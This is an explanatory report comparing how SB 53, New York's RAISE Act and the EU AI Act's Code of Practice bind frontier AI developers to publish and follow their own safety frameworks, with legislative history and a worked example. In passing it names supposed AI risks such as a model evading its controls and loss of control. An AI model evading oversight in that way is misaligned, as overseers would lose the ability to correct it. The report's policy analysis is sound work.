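# The duty to publish and follow a safety framework as the common model of frontier AI regulation

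## What these laws require and what else was on offer

Frontier AI regulation governs developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text and computer code, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The European Union, California and New York have adopted such rules since 2024, and all three rely mainly on the same duty. A developer must write a safety framework, a document that states which severe risks it tests for, what level of risk triggers action and what safeguards it will apply. It must disclose the framework in some form and comply with it. The developer chooses most of the content. This publish-and-follow duty is set by statute in California and New York, while in the EU it is part of the Code of Practice, a voluntary text that companies sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

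Lawmakers could instead have required a licence for each model, ordered outside tests, made developers pay for any harm their models cause, or limited the computing power used in training.

### Frontier models and FLOP

Legislators have mostly defined "frontier" models by the amount of arithmetic used to train them. A model learns by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, over a long run of calculations on specialised chips. Engineers count those calculations in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP is a total, but people often confuse it with operations per second, which is a speed.

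California's SB 53 (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would need about four months at full speed to reach that total. The EU's threshold for its heaviest duties is ten times lower, at 10^25, and the European AI Office can also designate smaller models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts three models above 10^26 and around fifteen between the two thresholds, based on public estimates in May 2026.

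Computation is only a proxy for danger. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, point out that more efficient training could put a risky model below California's threshold, and that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek already fell below it. The statute therefore directs a state department to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027. It also requires a framework only from a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York uses the same computation and revenue thresholds.

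### What a safety framework contains

The core of most frameworks is what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an if-then commitment, under which the developer applies a given safeguard if tests show that a model has reached a given capability. In a typical example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a threshold for models that give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Once a model crosses it, the framework requires strong protections against misuse before outside release, along with security controls against theft of the model. A higher threshold covers models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. If a model reaches that threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

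Other rules cover how often to test, who inside the company signs off, and when to revise the document. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that helped to originate the idea, covers twelve published frameworks. All twelve include safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability, but only nine define capability thresholds and eight set conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. The thresholds are mostly verbal descriptions. Bengio and colleagues note that AI frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk that aviation and nuclear regulators use.

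These commitments sometimes change what a company does. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the highest cybersecurity threshold in its framework. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and chose the controls, and the new laws adopt this arrangement.

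### From company policy to law

METR introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic published the first example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September that year, and OpenAI (2023) followed with a trial version of its framework on 18 December. Neither company was legally required to publish a framework, and each could change its own at will. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026.

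On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks before the following summit, in France. Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai were among them, and four more companies joined later. The two governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each company to define the point at which a severe risk would become "intolerable" and to explain how it chose that point. A company that cannot keep a model's risks below that point must not develop or deploy the model at all. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty. By December 2025, METR counted twelve of the twenty signatories as having published a framework.

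Legislation came in quick succession:

- **European Union.** The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Code of Practice appeared on 10 July 2025, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025.
- **California.** Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, as Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, reported. It took effect on 1 January 2026.
- **New York.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) on 19 December 2025 and an amendment that gave it its final form on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

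The California legislature openly built on what companies already did. Its findings describe the frameworks as an established industry best practice and cite uneven reporting as the reason to make them compulsory. A large developer must now "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that the law does not specify the framework's standards or methods, but requires a company to follow those it sets.

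SB 53 and New York's final act leave out the Seoul text's commitment to hold back a model whose risks the developer cannot contain. Both laws use the same language to require a developer to describe how it sets thresholds and applies safeguards. They make the developer's promises legally binding but let it decide how much to promise, so it has a duty to hold back such a model only if its own framework includes that commitment.

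SB 53 also sets a lower threshold for catastrophe than some companies do. It defines "catastrophic risk" as, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. OpenAI's framework focuses on harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Partly because of such differences, companies have begun to keep two sets of documents. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to address SB 53 and the EU Code, while its older framework remains the basis of its internal practices, including those that go beyond the legal requirements. Anthropic likewise handles the statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. A company's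 legal commitments may therefore be set out somewhere other than in its best-known safety policy.

### The alternatives

**Licensing** means that a developer may not train or release a model until a public authority has approved it, much as a drug company may not sell a new medicine until the regulator clears it. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. In 2026 the White House briefly explored government review before release, after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that can reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The resulting executive order, issued in June, set up only a voluntary scheme.

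**Mandated evaluation** requires a developer to have its models tested or its practices audited by the state or by an independent body, such as an independent verification organisation (a private assessor with government credentials). Depending on the statute, the evaluator may only report a bad result, or the result may block release, which makes the scheme close to licensing. Legislators included third-party checks in drafts of both SB 53 and RAISE but later removed them, while Illinois kept them in its bill, SB 315.

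Under **strict liability**, a developer pays for the harm its model causes, whether or not it was careless. A court rules after the harm has happened and doesn't have to decide what a careful developer would have done, which is a hard technical question. The developer has to decide that beforehand, knowing it will pay if it gets it wrong. This works only if victims can trace the harm to a model and the developer can pay. A company just over California's revenue threshold takes in about $500 million a year, so it might be unable to pay for a catastrophe, which the law defines as starting at $1 billion in property damage.

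A **compute cap** is an upper limit on the computation that a developer may use, for one training run or in total. A legislature or agency sets the number before training begins, without examining any particular model. Caps are easy to confuse with thresholds because both use the same unit. A developer that passes 10^26 operations falls under SB 53, whereas a cap at 10^26 would forbid the training run. Limiting the pace of progress is a related idea that has received attention within the industry. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a set of proposed principles for AI legislation.

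| Approach | Who decides what is safe | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish-and-follow duty | The developer; the state can penalise departures from the framework | Before release, with penalties after a breach |
| Licensing | A public authority | Before training or release |
| Mandated evaluation | A state tester or independent auditor, at least in part | Before release or at regular intervals |
| Strict liability | The developer chooses its precautions; a court assigns the cost | After harm |
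| Compute cap | A legislature or agency, for all models at once | Before training |

Much of the disagreement over these approaches is about knowledge and incentives. The developer knows its model best, and testing methods change quickly, so a detailed rule written by a legislature may soon be out of date. But the developer also gains from a fast release and would not suffer all the harm from a disaster, which is a reason to give the decision to someone else. A government could combine several approaches, for instance by making a sound framework a condition of a licence.

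### Two questions

The three regimes seem to have converged only in part. CSIS compares nine texts, including the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic as well as enacted laws, and finds that they broadly agree on method. Developers write a framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. The texts differ on scope, with the EU's rules covering more models and a wider range of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. Two laws that both require a framework can still demand quite different things of a company, particularly if one regulator can reject a weak framework and another can only check whether the company followed it.

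The second question is whether this common model keeps the alternatives out. It might do so through lock-in, where an early choice makes later ones much harder or politically impossible. Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma: governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Defenders of the California approach see it as a first step. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, describes the state as starting with structured transparency to build the evidence for later regulation. If Congress adopted the state model and combined it with pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law, the federal duty to publish and follow a framework could stop states from adding licences, audits or stricter liability rules. The White House asked for pre-emption in its legislative recommendations of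 March 2026.

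## How the EU Code, SB 53 and RAISE bind a developer to its own framework

In California and New York, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework breaks state law. The EU reaches a similar result less directly. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable models) to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. The first of the ten commitments in its Safety and Security chapter is to adopt a framework.

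According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a provider that declines to sign the Code can use other appropriate methods to show that it complies with the AI Act. It then doesn't have to give the EU a framework, but it must still evaluate its models and reduce their risks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to have a framework, but neither contains a separate duty to test a model or make it safe.

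New York's law is largely a copy of California's. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, lists what the March 2026 amendment took from California's law: the framework and its contents, the definition of catastrophic risk, the revenue test, the report that accompanies each new model, regular summaries of risks from internal use, and the option to report incidents under equivalent federal rules. The amendment also removed the requirement for an annual outside audit and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. New York's own provisions mainly concern registration, reporting deadlines, rulemaking and fines.

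### Which developers need a framework

Either state's law covers a developer once it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, even if it has not finished or released anything. Only "large" developers need a framework. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a laboratory that first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes large on 1 January 2027. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a small laboratory with a high-revenue parent company is large from the beginning.

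Developers below the revenue line have lighter duties. They must publish a short report with each new frontier model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The penalty clauses for these duties apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that ignores the duties faces no fine under those clauses.

RAISE applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. This limit probably excludes few commercial models, since a chatbot available nationwide also operates in New York. SB 53 has no express geographical limit, although Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state law does not reach beyond the state. RAISE exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities, along with Empire AI, a public-private research consortium. SB 53 instead makes an exception where it strictly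 conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, with no revenue test. It applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote that they had assumed about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and suggested that the Commission update the threshold or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

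### What the framework must contain

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, lists ten topics that a framework must address. They include the developer's use of recognised standards, its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, and its review of both before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover outside assessors, updates, the security of unreleased model weights, incidents and internal governance. The last topic is risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades its controls.

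SB 53 requires a developer only to describe how it "approaches" each topic. A company could arguably meet this requirement for outside assessors by writing that it decides case by case whether to invite them. The codified New York text, in New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), lists the same ten topics but requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum think tank, Gluck says the change of verb may make no practical difference and notes that neither law expressly requires any specific test. The words "in detail" could matter more than the verb, because they give New York's attorney general a firmer basis for arguing that a vague paragraph does not comply.

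The Code is much more demanding. A signatory must adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. For each major risk, it must normally define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also describe the safeguards required at each tier and estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far.

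Every signatory of the EU Code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as risks to critical infrastructure or democratic processes. The Code describes the attackers against whom a signatory must protect its models, including insiders and outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation.

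The Code differs most from the two state laws on the decision to go ahead with a model. A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that fail. If the risks are not acceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and where necessary restrict, withhold or withdraw it. The Code gives no figure for "acceptable" and lets the signatory write the criteria, but the signatory must justify them to a regulator, which neither state requires.

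### Who sees the framework, and what a developer may leave out

The phrase "publish and follow" fits California and New York better than it fits the EU. In both states, a large developer may redact parts of the framework on its website to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Neither statute requires it to send the full text to a state agency, so officials start with the same redacted document as everyone else and would have to obtain the rest another way, such as through a lawsuit.

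A signatory to the Code gives the AI Office access to its unredacted framework within five business days of approving it, but can comply fully without ever making the framework public. It must publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It can leave out details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It need not publish even a summary if all its models qualify as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

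When reporting on individual models under SB 53 and RAISE, a large developer publishes summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A signatory to the EU Code gives the AI Office a Model Report that justifies its decision to proceed and includes all test results relevant to the systemic risks. The report also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge for themselves what a score means. American officials do not routinely receive comparable material.

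Regulators in California and New York receive one confidential document from the developer, a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. In California the developer may choose another reasonable schedule and inform the Office of Emergency Services, which collects the summaries, but in New York the regulator has to agree to the schedule.

| Event | California | New York | EU Code |
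|---|---|---|---|
| Material change to the framework | Publish within 30 days | Publish within 30 days | Give the AI Office access within 5 business days of approval |
| Release of a new model | Publish a report by release | Publish a report by release | Give the AI Office a Model Report by release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
| Serious safety incident | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of establishing it or having reason to believe it occurred | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
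| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | No separate deadline |

### Changing the promise

Both states require a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's approval, and neither statute sets a standard for the justification. A developer must follow its current framework, but it can remove a safeguard from the next version for commercial reasons, as long as it publishes the change and explains it honestly. Publication may discourage some changes, because customers, journalists and legislators can compare the versions.

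Under the Code, a signatory must record in a changelog how and why it has changed its framework. It must also assess the framework at least every 12 months after it puts a model on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. The assessment must list any times the signatory departed from the framework and why.

The updated framework must remain state of the art, so a signatory that deletes an effective safeguard must replace it with a comparable one or show that the risk is acceptable without it. Because this standard depends partly on what other developers do, it may offer less protection if the leading companies all relax their frameworks at about the same time.

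### Breaches and enforcement in the two states

Both state laws penalise the same four failures by a large developer:

- failing to publish or submit a compliant document;
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework;
- failing to report a critical safety incident;
- failing to comply with the framework.

An exception protects statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. It does not cover violations of the framework itself, so a company that skips a promised test by honest mistake has still broken the law. The severity of the violation affects the penalty.

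In California, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Neither California nor New York defines what counts as one violation. If a company releases a model without a promised safeguard, a court would have to decide whether that is one violation or a new one for each day the model stays available.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on serious safety risks. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general about a violation or a specific and substantial danger, and a large developer must give them a way to report anonymously within the company. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company ran a test it promised to run, so the attorney general may depend on such reports. New York's legislators removed similar protections from RAISE in the March amendment.

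Under the RAISE Act, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act gives private individuals no right to sue. It also sets up a dedicated regulator within the Department of Financial Services, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust). Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported on 21 September that Marc Gilman, a former compliance chief at an AI security company, would be its deputy director. DIGIT opened registration on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced her own enforcement unit.

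New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement names the company, its main owners and its contacts, and the developer also pays a share of the office's costs. DIGIT can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement. Registration differs from a safety licence because the required information is about the company rather than the safety of its models, and the statute lists no ground on which DIGIT could refuse a filing over a dangerous model.

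DIGIT's power to make rules could matter more. New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) authorises the office to adopt regulations that implement the act and to consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks. California's agencies have no comparable general power. New York could therefore require much more disclosure without new legislation, but the text does not clearly allow DIGIT to set capability thresholds or forbid a release.

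Secondary sources disagree about several of New York's provisions, mostly because they describe different versions of the law. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424* (2026), a page from a legal database, gives the effective date as 19 March 2026, which is 90 days after Hochul signed the original act. The amendment changed the date to 1 January 2027, as New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) confirms. The original act also set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

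Gluck lists court orders ("injunctive or declaratory relief") among New York's remedies, but the penalty section of the Assembly's text allows only fines. SB 53 also gives no power to stop a release. Both laws preserve remedies under other laws, so an attorney general might still seek a court order under a general statute on unlawful business practices.

### The AI Office's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through the AI Office since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, the AI Office's main powers are to request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block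 market access*, the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a company just for refusing a request for information. Article 93 of the Act also covers withdrawing or recalling a model.

These fines are for breaches of the Act. The Code has no penalties of its own, so a signatory that breaks its framework does not automatically commit an offence. Breaking the framework would, however, be evidence that the signatory had failed to reduce a systemic risk as Article 55 requires. The signatory would also find it harder to rely on the Code as proof of compliance and would have to show in some other way that it had met its duties.

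The Digital Omnibus, a separate EU law that has caused some confusion about dates, postponed part of the AI Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for rules on high-risk AI systems, which govern particular uses of AI in sensitive areas. While the Omnibus was still a proposal, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that this delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. The final law expanded the office's role by giving it sole responsibility for supervising AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model.

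### A worked example

Suppose a company called Tarn has annual revenue of $20 billion, offers its models in California, New York and the EU, and has signed the Code. In January 2027 it adopts a framework in which it promises not to release a model that gives novices substantial help in making a known biological weapon unless a filter screens every answer for such material.

In California, Tarn posts the framework on its website. The attorney general can check that it addresses all ten topics and contains no false statements, but has no ground to object that the filter is too weak. The same applies in New York, except that Tarn must also register and pay its share of DIGIT's costs. To hide how the filter works, Tarn may redact the technical details in both states, giving its reasons.

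In the EU, Tarn gives the AI Office the full text and has to justify its view that the filter makes the risk acceptable. If the AI Office doubts this, it can ask for more information or run its own evaluation of a model. The two states would also have accepted a framework with no such promise and looser descriptions of its thresholds and safeguards, but a signatory to the Code must have criteria for biological risk and may not proceed when a model fails them.

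On Monday 1 March, Tarn approves a new, weaker version of its framework, which lets it release such a model with either the filter or a monthly review of suspicious accounts. Under both state laws, it has until 31 March to publish the change and a justification. It could write that its competitors already offer similar models without a filter. If that is true, neither attorney general could penalise the change.

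Tarn must give the AI Office access to the new version, with a changelog, by 8 March. Tarn would find this version hard to defend, because a monthly review cannot prevent a user from obtaining dangerous instructions between reviews. The Code gives the AI Office no veto over amendments, but the Office can use its powers under the Act to investigate whether Tarn still reduces the risk adequately.

The statutes also don't specify when a change to a framework takes effect. If Tarn released the model on 15 March with only the monthly review, the framework on its website would still include the filter. An attorney general could argue that the published version binds the company until it posts a new one. Tarn could reply that the law expressly allows it 30 days to publish.

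In June, Tarn releases a model past the threshold without the filter or the review that its framework promised. California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. If Tarn also falsely stated in its report on the model that it had followed its framework, that second violation could bring the total to $2 million. In New York, the same two violations could cost up to $4 million if the court treated one of them as a subsequent violation. Neither statute gives the state the power to take the model off the market.

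The AI Office could order Tarn to install the filter, restrict the model or recall it. If the Commission found that Tarn had breached the Act intentionally or negligently, it could also fine the company up to $600 million, or 3% of its turnover.

### Fines and revenue

The maximum fines are tiny for a company of Tarn's size. California's $1 million is about 0.005% of Tarn's annual revenue, and New York's $3 million for a repeat violation is about 0.015%. Even for the smallest company that counts as large, with revenue just above $500 million, the two maximums are about 0.2% and 0.6%.

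The EU's maximum fine is €15 million for a company with turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for a larger one. California would have to prove 600 separate violations to reach the amount that the Commission could impose on Tarn in a single decision. These are maximums, and the actual fine depends on how serious the breach is.

A fine also matters less if releasing the model is profitable. Suppose the filter would delay Tarn's release by a month and cost it $50 million in sales. In California and New York, breaking the promise would make financial sense unless bad publicity or later lawsuits cost the company more than the difference between those sales and the fine. In the EU, the fine could be twelve times the gain, and the Commission could also stop the sales by restricting the model.

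### How far the regimes have converged

California and New York now have almost the same framework duty. Cooley considers a harmonised approach to compliance feasible, and a company can probably use one framework in both states, though it would have extra work to register and to report incidents faster. DIGIT's rules could later make the two states' requirements differ more.

The EU Code relies on a developer's own framework, as SB 53 and RAISE do, but gives it different legal force. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which addresses both SB 53 and the Code, suggests that one document can be used for both, though it has to meet the stricter standard on each point. A framework that does only what SB 53 requires would fail the Code's tests on measurable tiers, safety margins and the decision to proceed. Satisfying the Code would cover much of the ten topics in the American laws, but the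 developer would have to publish the framework itself, not just a summary.

Once a large developer posts a framework under SB 53 or RAISE, the state can enforce every specific promise in it. A company that posts its detailed EU framework therefore takes on more legal risk in America than a competitor that posts general statements. The fines are small, but the two laws still give a developer some reason to keep its public framework vague and save the detail for the confidential version it gives the AI Office.

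## Why the three regimes came to resemble one another

In California and New York, legislators wrote some form of the framework duty into each major bill on frontier AI from 2024 onward. Early versions also included outside audits, a ban on releasing dangerous models and much larger fines. The two state laws are alike largely because legislators in both states removed most of these before the laws were final. The EU's drafters worked at the same time, and partly with the same people, but kept more requirements beyond the framework duty.

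### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, California's first attempt, in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) shows that by April the bill also placed duties on companies that supply computing power and created a state body to oversee developers. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August, all of which kept both provisions. The final votes came on 28 and 29 August, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

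The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a bill analysis, also describes what SB 1047, a bill from the previous year, would have required. Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against intruders and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable precautions. The bill banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also required audits, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* describes as annual, and made computing providers check whether a customer intended to train a covered model.

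A first offence could cost a developer up to 10% of what it spent on computing to train the model, and a later one up to 30%. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also ask a court to order a developer to stop.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Silicon Valley had opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), and Newsom noted in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were based in the state. His main stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to large models even in basic uses. But he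 agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted."

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test. His point about smaller models applies to SB 53 at least as much. The two bills differ far more in how much they require of developers, which suggests that the weight of the duties mattered more than the veto message implies. In Newsom's defence, treating harmless uses strictly is not much of a problem when the law only requires a developer to publish a plan and follow it.

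### The case for starting with disclosure

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, to lead a working group on frontier models. The group published a draft of its report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) endorses no bill but explains why a state should begin by requiring information.

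The case for disclosure started from how little anyone knew about the worst risks. The evidence on AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of control was growing but incomplete, and some experts expected society-wide harm within months while others thought it was decades away. Developers had the best information and shared little of it. In a 2024 transparency index, the leading companies averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects in use. If companies had to disclose their safety practices, the government could judge whether it needed stronger rules. Disclosure would also be fairly cheap, because companies already produce much of the information for their own use.

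Bommasani and colleagues call their whole approach "trust but verify". They argue that a government should draw on what developers know about their own models and also make sure that someone independent can check what they say. They support this with the history of two industries. Tobacco companies confirmed in private research that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements that stressed doubt. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, but the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that transparency is "necessary but insufficient" and that outside assessment of AI risks is essential. Their most concrete proposals here are legal protections for independent researchers and whistleblowers, and they do not design a system of compulsory audits.

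The group also argues that early choices narrow later ones. Engineers designed the internet's first protocols for a small community of people who trusted one another. In 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, exposed weaknesses by spreading to between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day. Those weaknesses were still there when the network became commercial, and by then they were too deeply built in to remove. Bommasani and colleagues use the example to urge legislators to act while they still can.

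The history of tobacco regulation contains a closer parallel to a framework law. The first American regulation of cigarettes, in 1966, required each packet to carry the line "smoking may be hazardous to your health." Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line in place of stronger warnings, and weak federal rules then displaced tougher efforts by the states. A modest disclosure law can be an early choice that shapes later regulation.

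### SB 53 gains an audit and loses it

SB 53 began in 2025 as a bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0. On 9 July, three weeks after the working group's final report, Senator Scott Wiener announced that he was adding the duty to publish safety protocols. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, describes the new requirements as codifying voluntary agreements that leading developers had already made.

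A week later, Wiener accepted a set of amendments from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The most important required an annual audit by an independent firm, which would report whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol and identify any passage too unclear to check. The attorney general would receive a summary. The committee's analysis compared letting developers judge their own compliance to letting students grade their own exams, but accepted that AI auditing was an immature field, so the audits would begin only in 2030. On shutdown, a developer would only have to disclose whether it could switch its models off.

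By the time the bill reached Newsom in September, legislators had removed the audit. They had also cut the maximum fine for repeated, knowing violations that put lives at risk from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million. The July text required a developer to describe its safeguards "in specific detail", but the final text requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. One change made the bill stricter by requiring developers to "comply with" their protocol, where the July text had required them only to "write, implement" and publish it.

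### New York changes its model

New York's legislature passed RAISE in June 2025, before Wiener expanded SB 53, and the bill then looked more like SB 1047. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Its maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million matched those SB 1047 would have allowed for a $100 million model, and CSIS notes that an earlier version also used SB 1047's thresholds for computation and cost.

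Governor Kathy Hochul agreed in December 2025 to sign New York's RAISE Act only if the legislature then amended it. The amendment, which dropped the ban on release, reached the legislature in January 2026 and became law in March. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier* calls the result a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect", meaning the influence of California's laws on other states.

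It is less clear when New York dropped its audit requirement. Cooley dates the removal to the March amendment. CSIS reports that the requirement appeared in the initial version, met fierce opposition and was missing from the signed text. The California committee, writing in July 2025, treated it as part of the bill that had just passed, but its footnote links to an earlier print. If New York's legislators gave up the audit before September 2025, they cannot have been copying SB 53.

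| Provision | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted | RAISE, early text | RAISE, final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Disclose whether it exists | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Ban on releasing high-risk models | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Outside audit | Annual | Annual from 2030 | No | Annual | No |
| Duties on computing providers | Yes | No | No | No | No |
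| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine (first / later violation) | 10% / 30% of training compute cost | $1 million / $10 million | $1 million | $10 million / $30 million | $1 million / $3 million |

### The same people and companies

In the CSIS comparison, Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta attribute the overall resemblance to "coevolution" and doubt that the EU exported its rules to America. In their view, the first influential document was President Biden's 2023 executive order, which supplied the threshold of 10^26 operations. From then until 2025, legislators and drafters in several places worked in parallel and consulted many of the same people.

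Several people and organisations took part in more than one of these efforts. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, supported SB 1047 and, soon after its veto, began to chair the EU Code's working group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer in California and a vice-chair of the EU Code's transparency group, and he and his colleagues list Bengio as a reviewer of their draft. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action jointly issued *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), and two of the three went on to sponsor SB 53. Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied or advised nearly everywhere.

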